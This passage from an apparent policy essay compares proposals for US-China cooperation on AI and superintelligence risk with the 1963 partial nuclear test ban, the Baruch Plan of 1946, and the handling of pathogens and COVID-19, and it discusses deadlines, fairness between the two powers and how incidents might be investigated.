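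Delay may also matter more for superintelligence than it did for nuclear testing. If the partial test ban had come two years later, it would still have prevented fallout from later tests, but a ban on superintelligence that came one month too late might prevent nothing. Someone who takes the 1963 case as a guide could therefore underestimate how much the deadline matters.

Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The draft by Scher and colleagues would avoid that objection by giving China an equal place on the council, but this makes the draft harder for Washington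 to accept.

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) suggests a different comparison. A pathogen can harm the country it escapes from as well as its rivals, so both governments have a reason to exchange warnings even while they compete. That fits the new incident channel better than the missile comparison does. But COVID-19 showed that governments can share a danger and still argue about who caused it, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an incident as well as how to report one.
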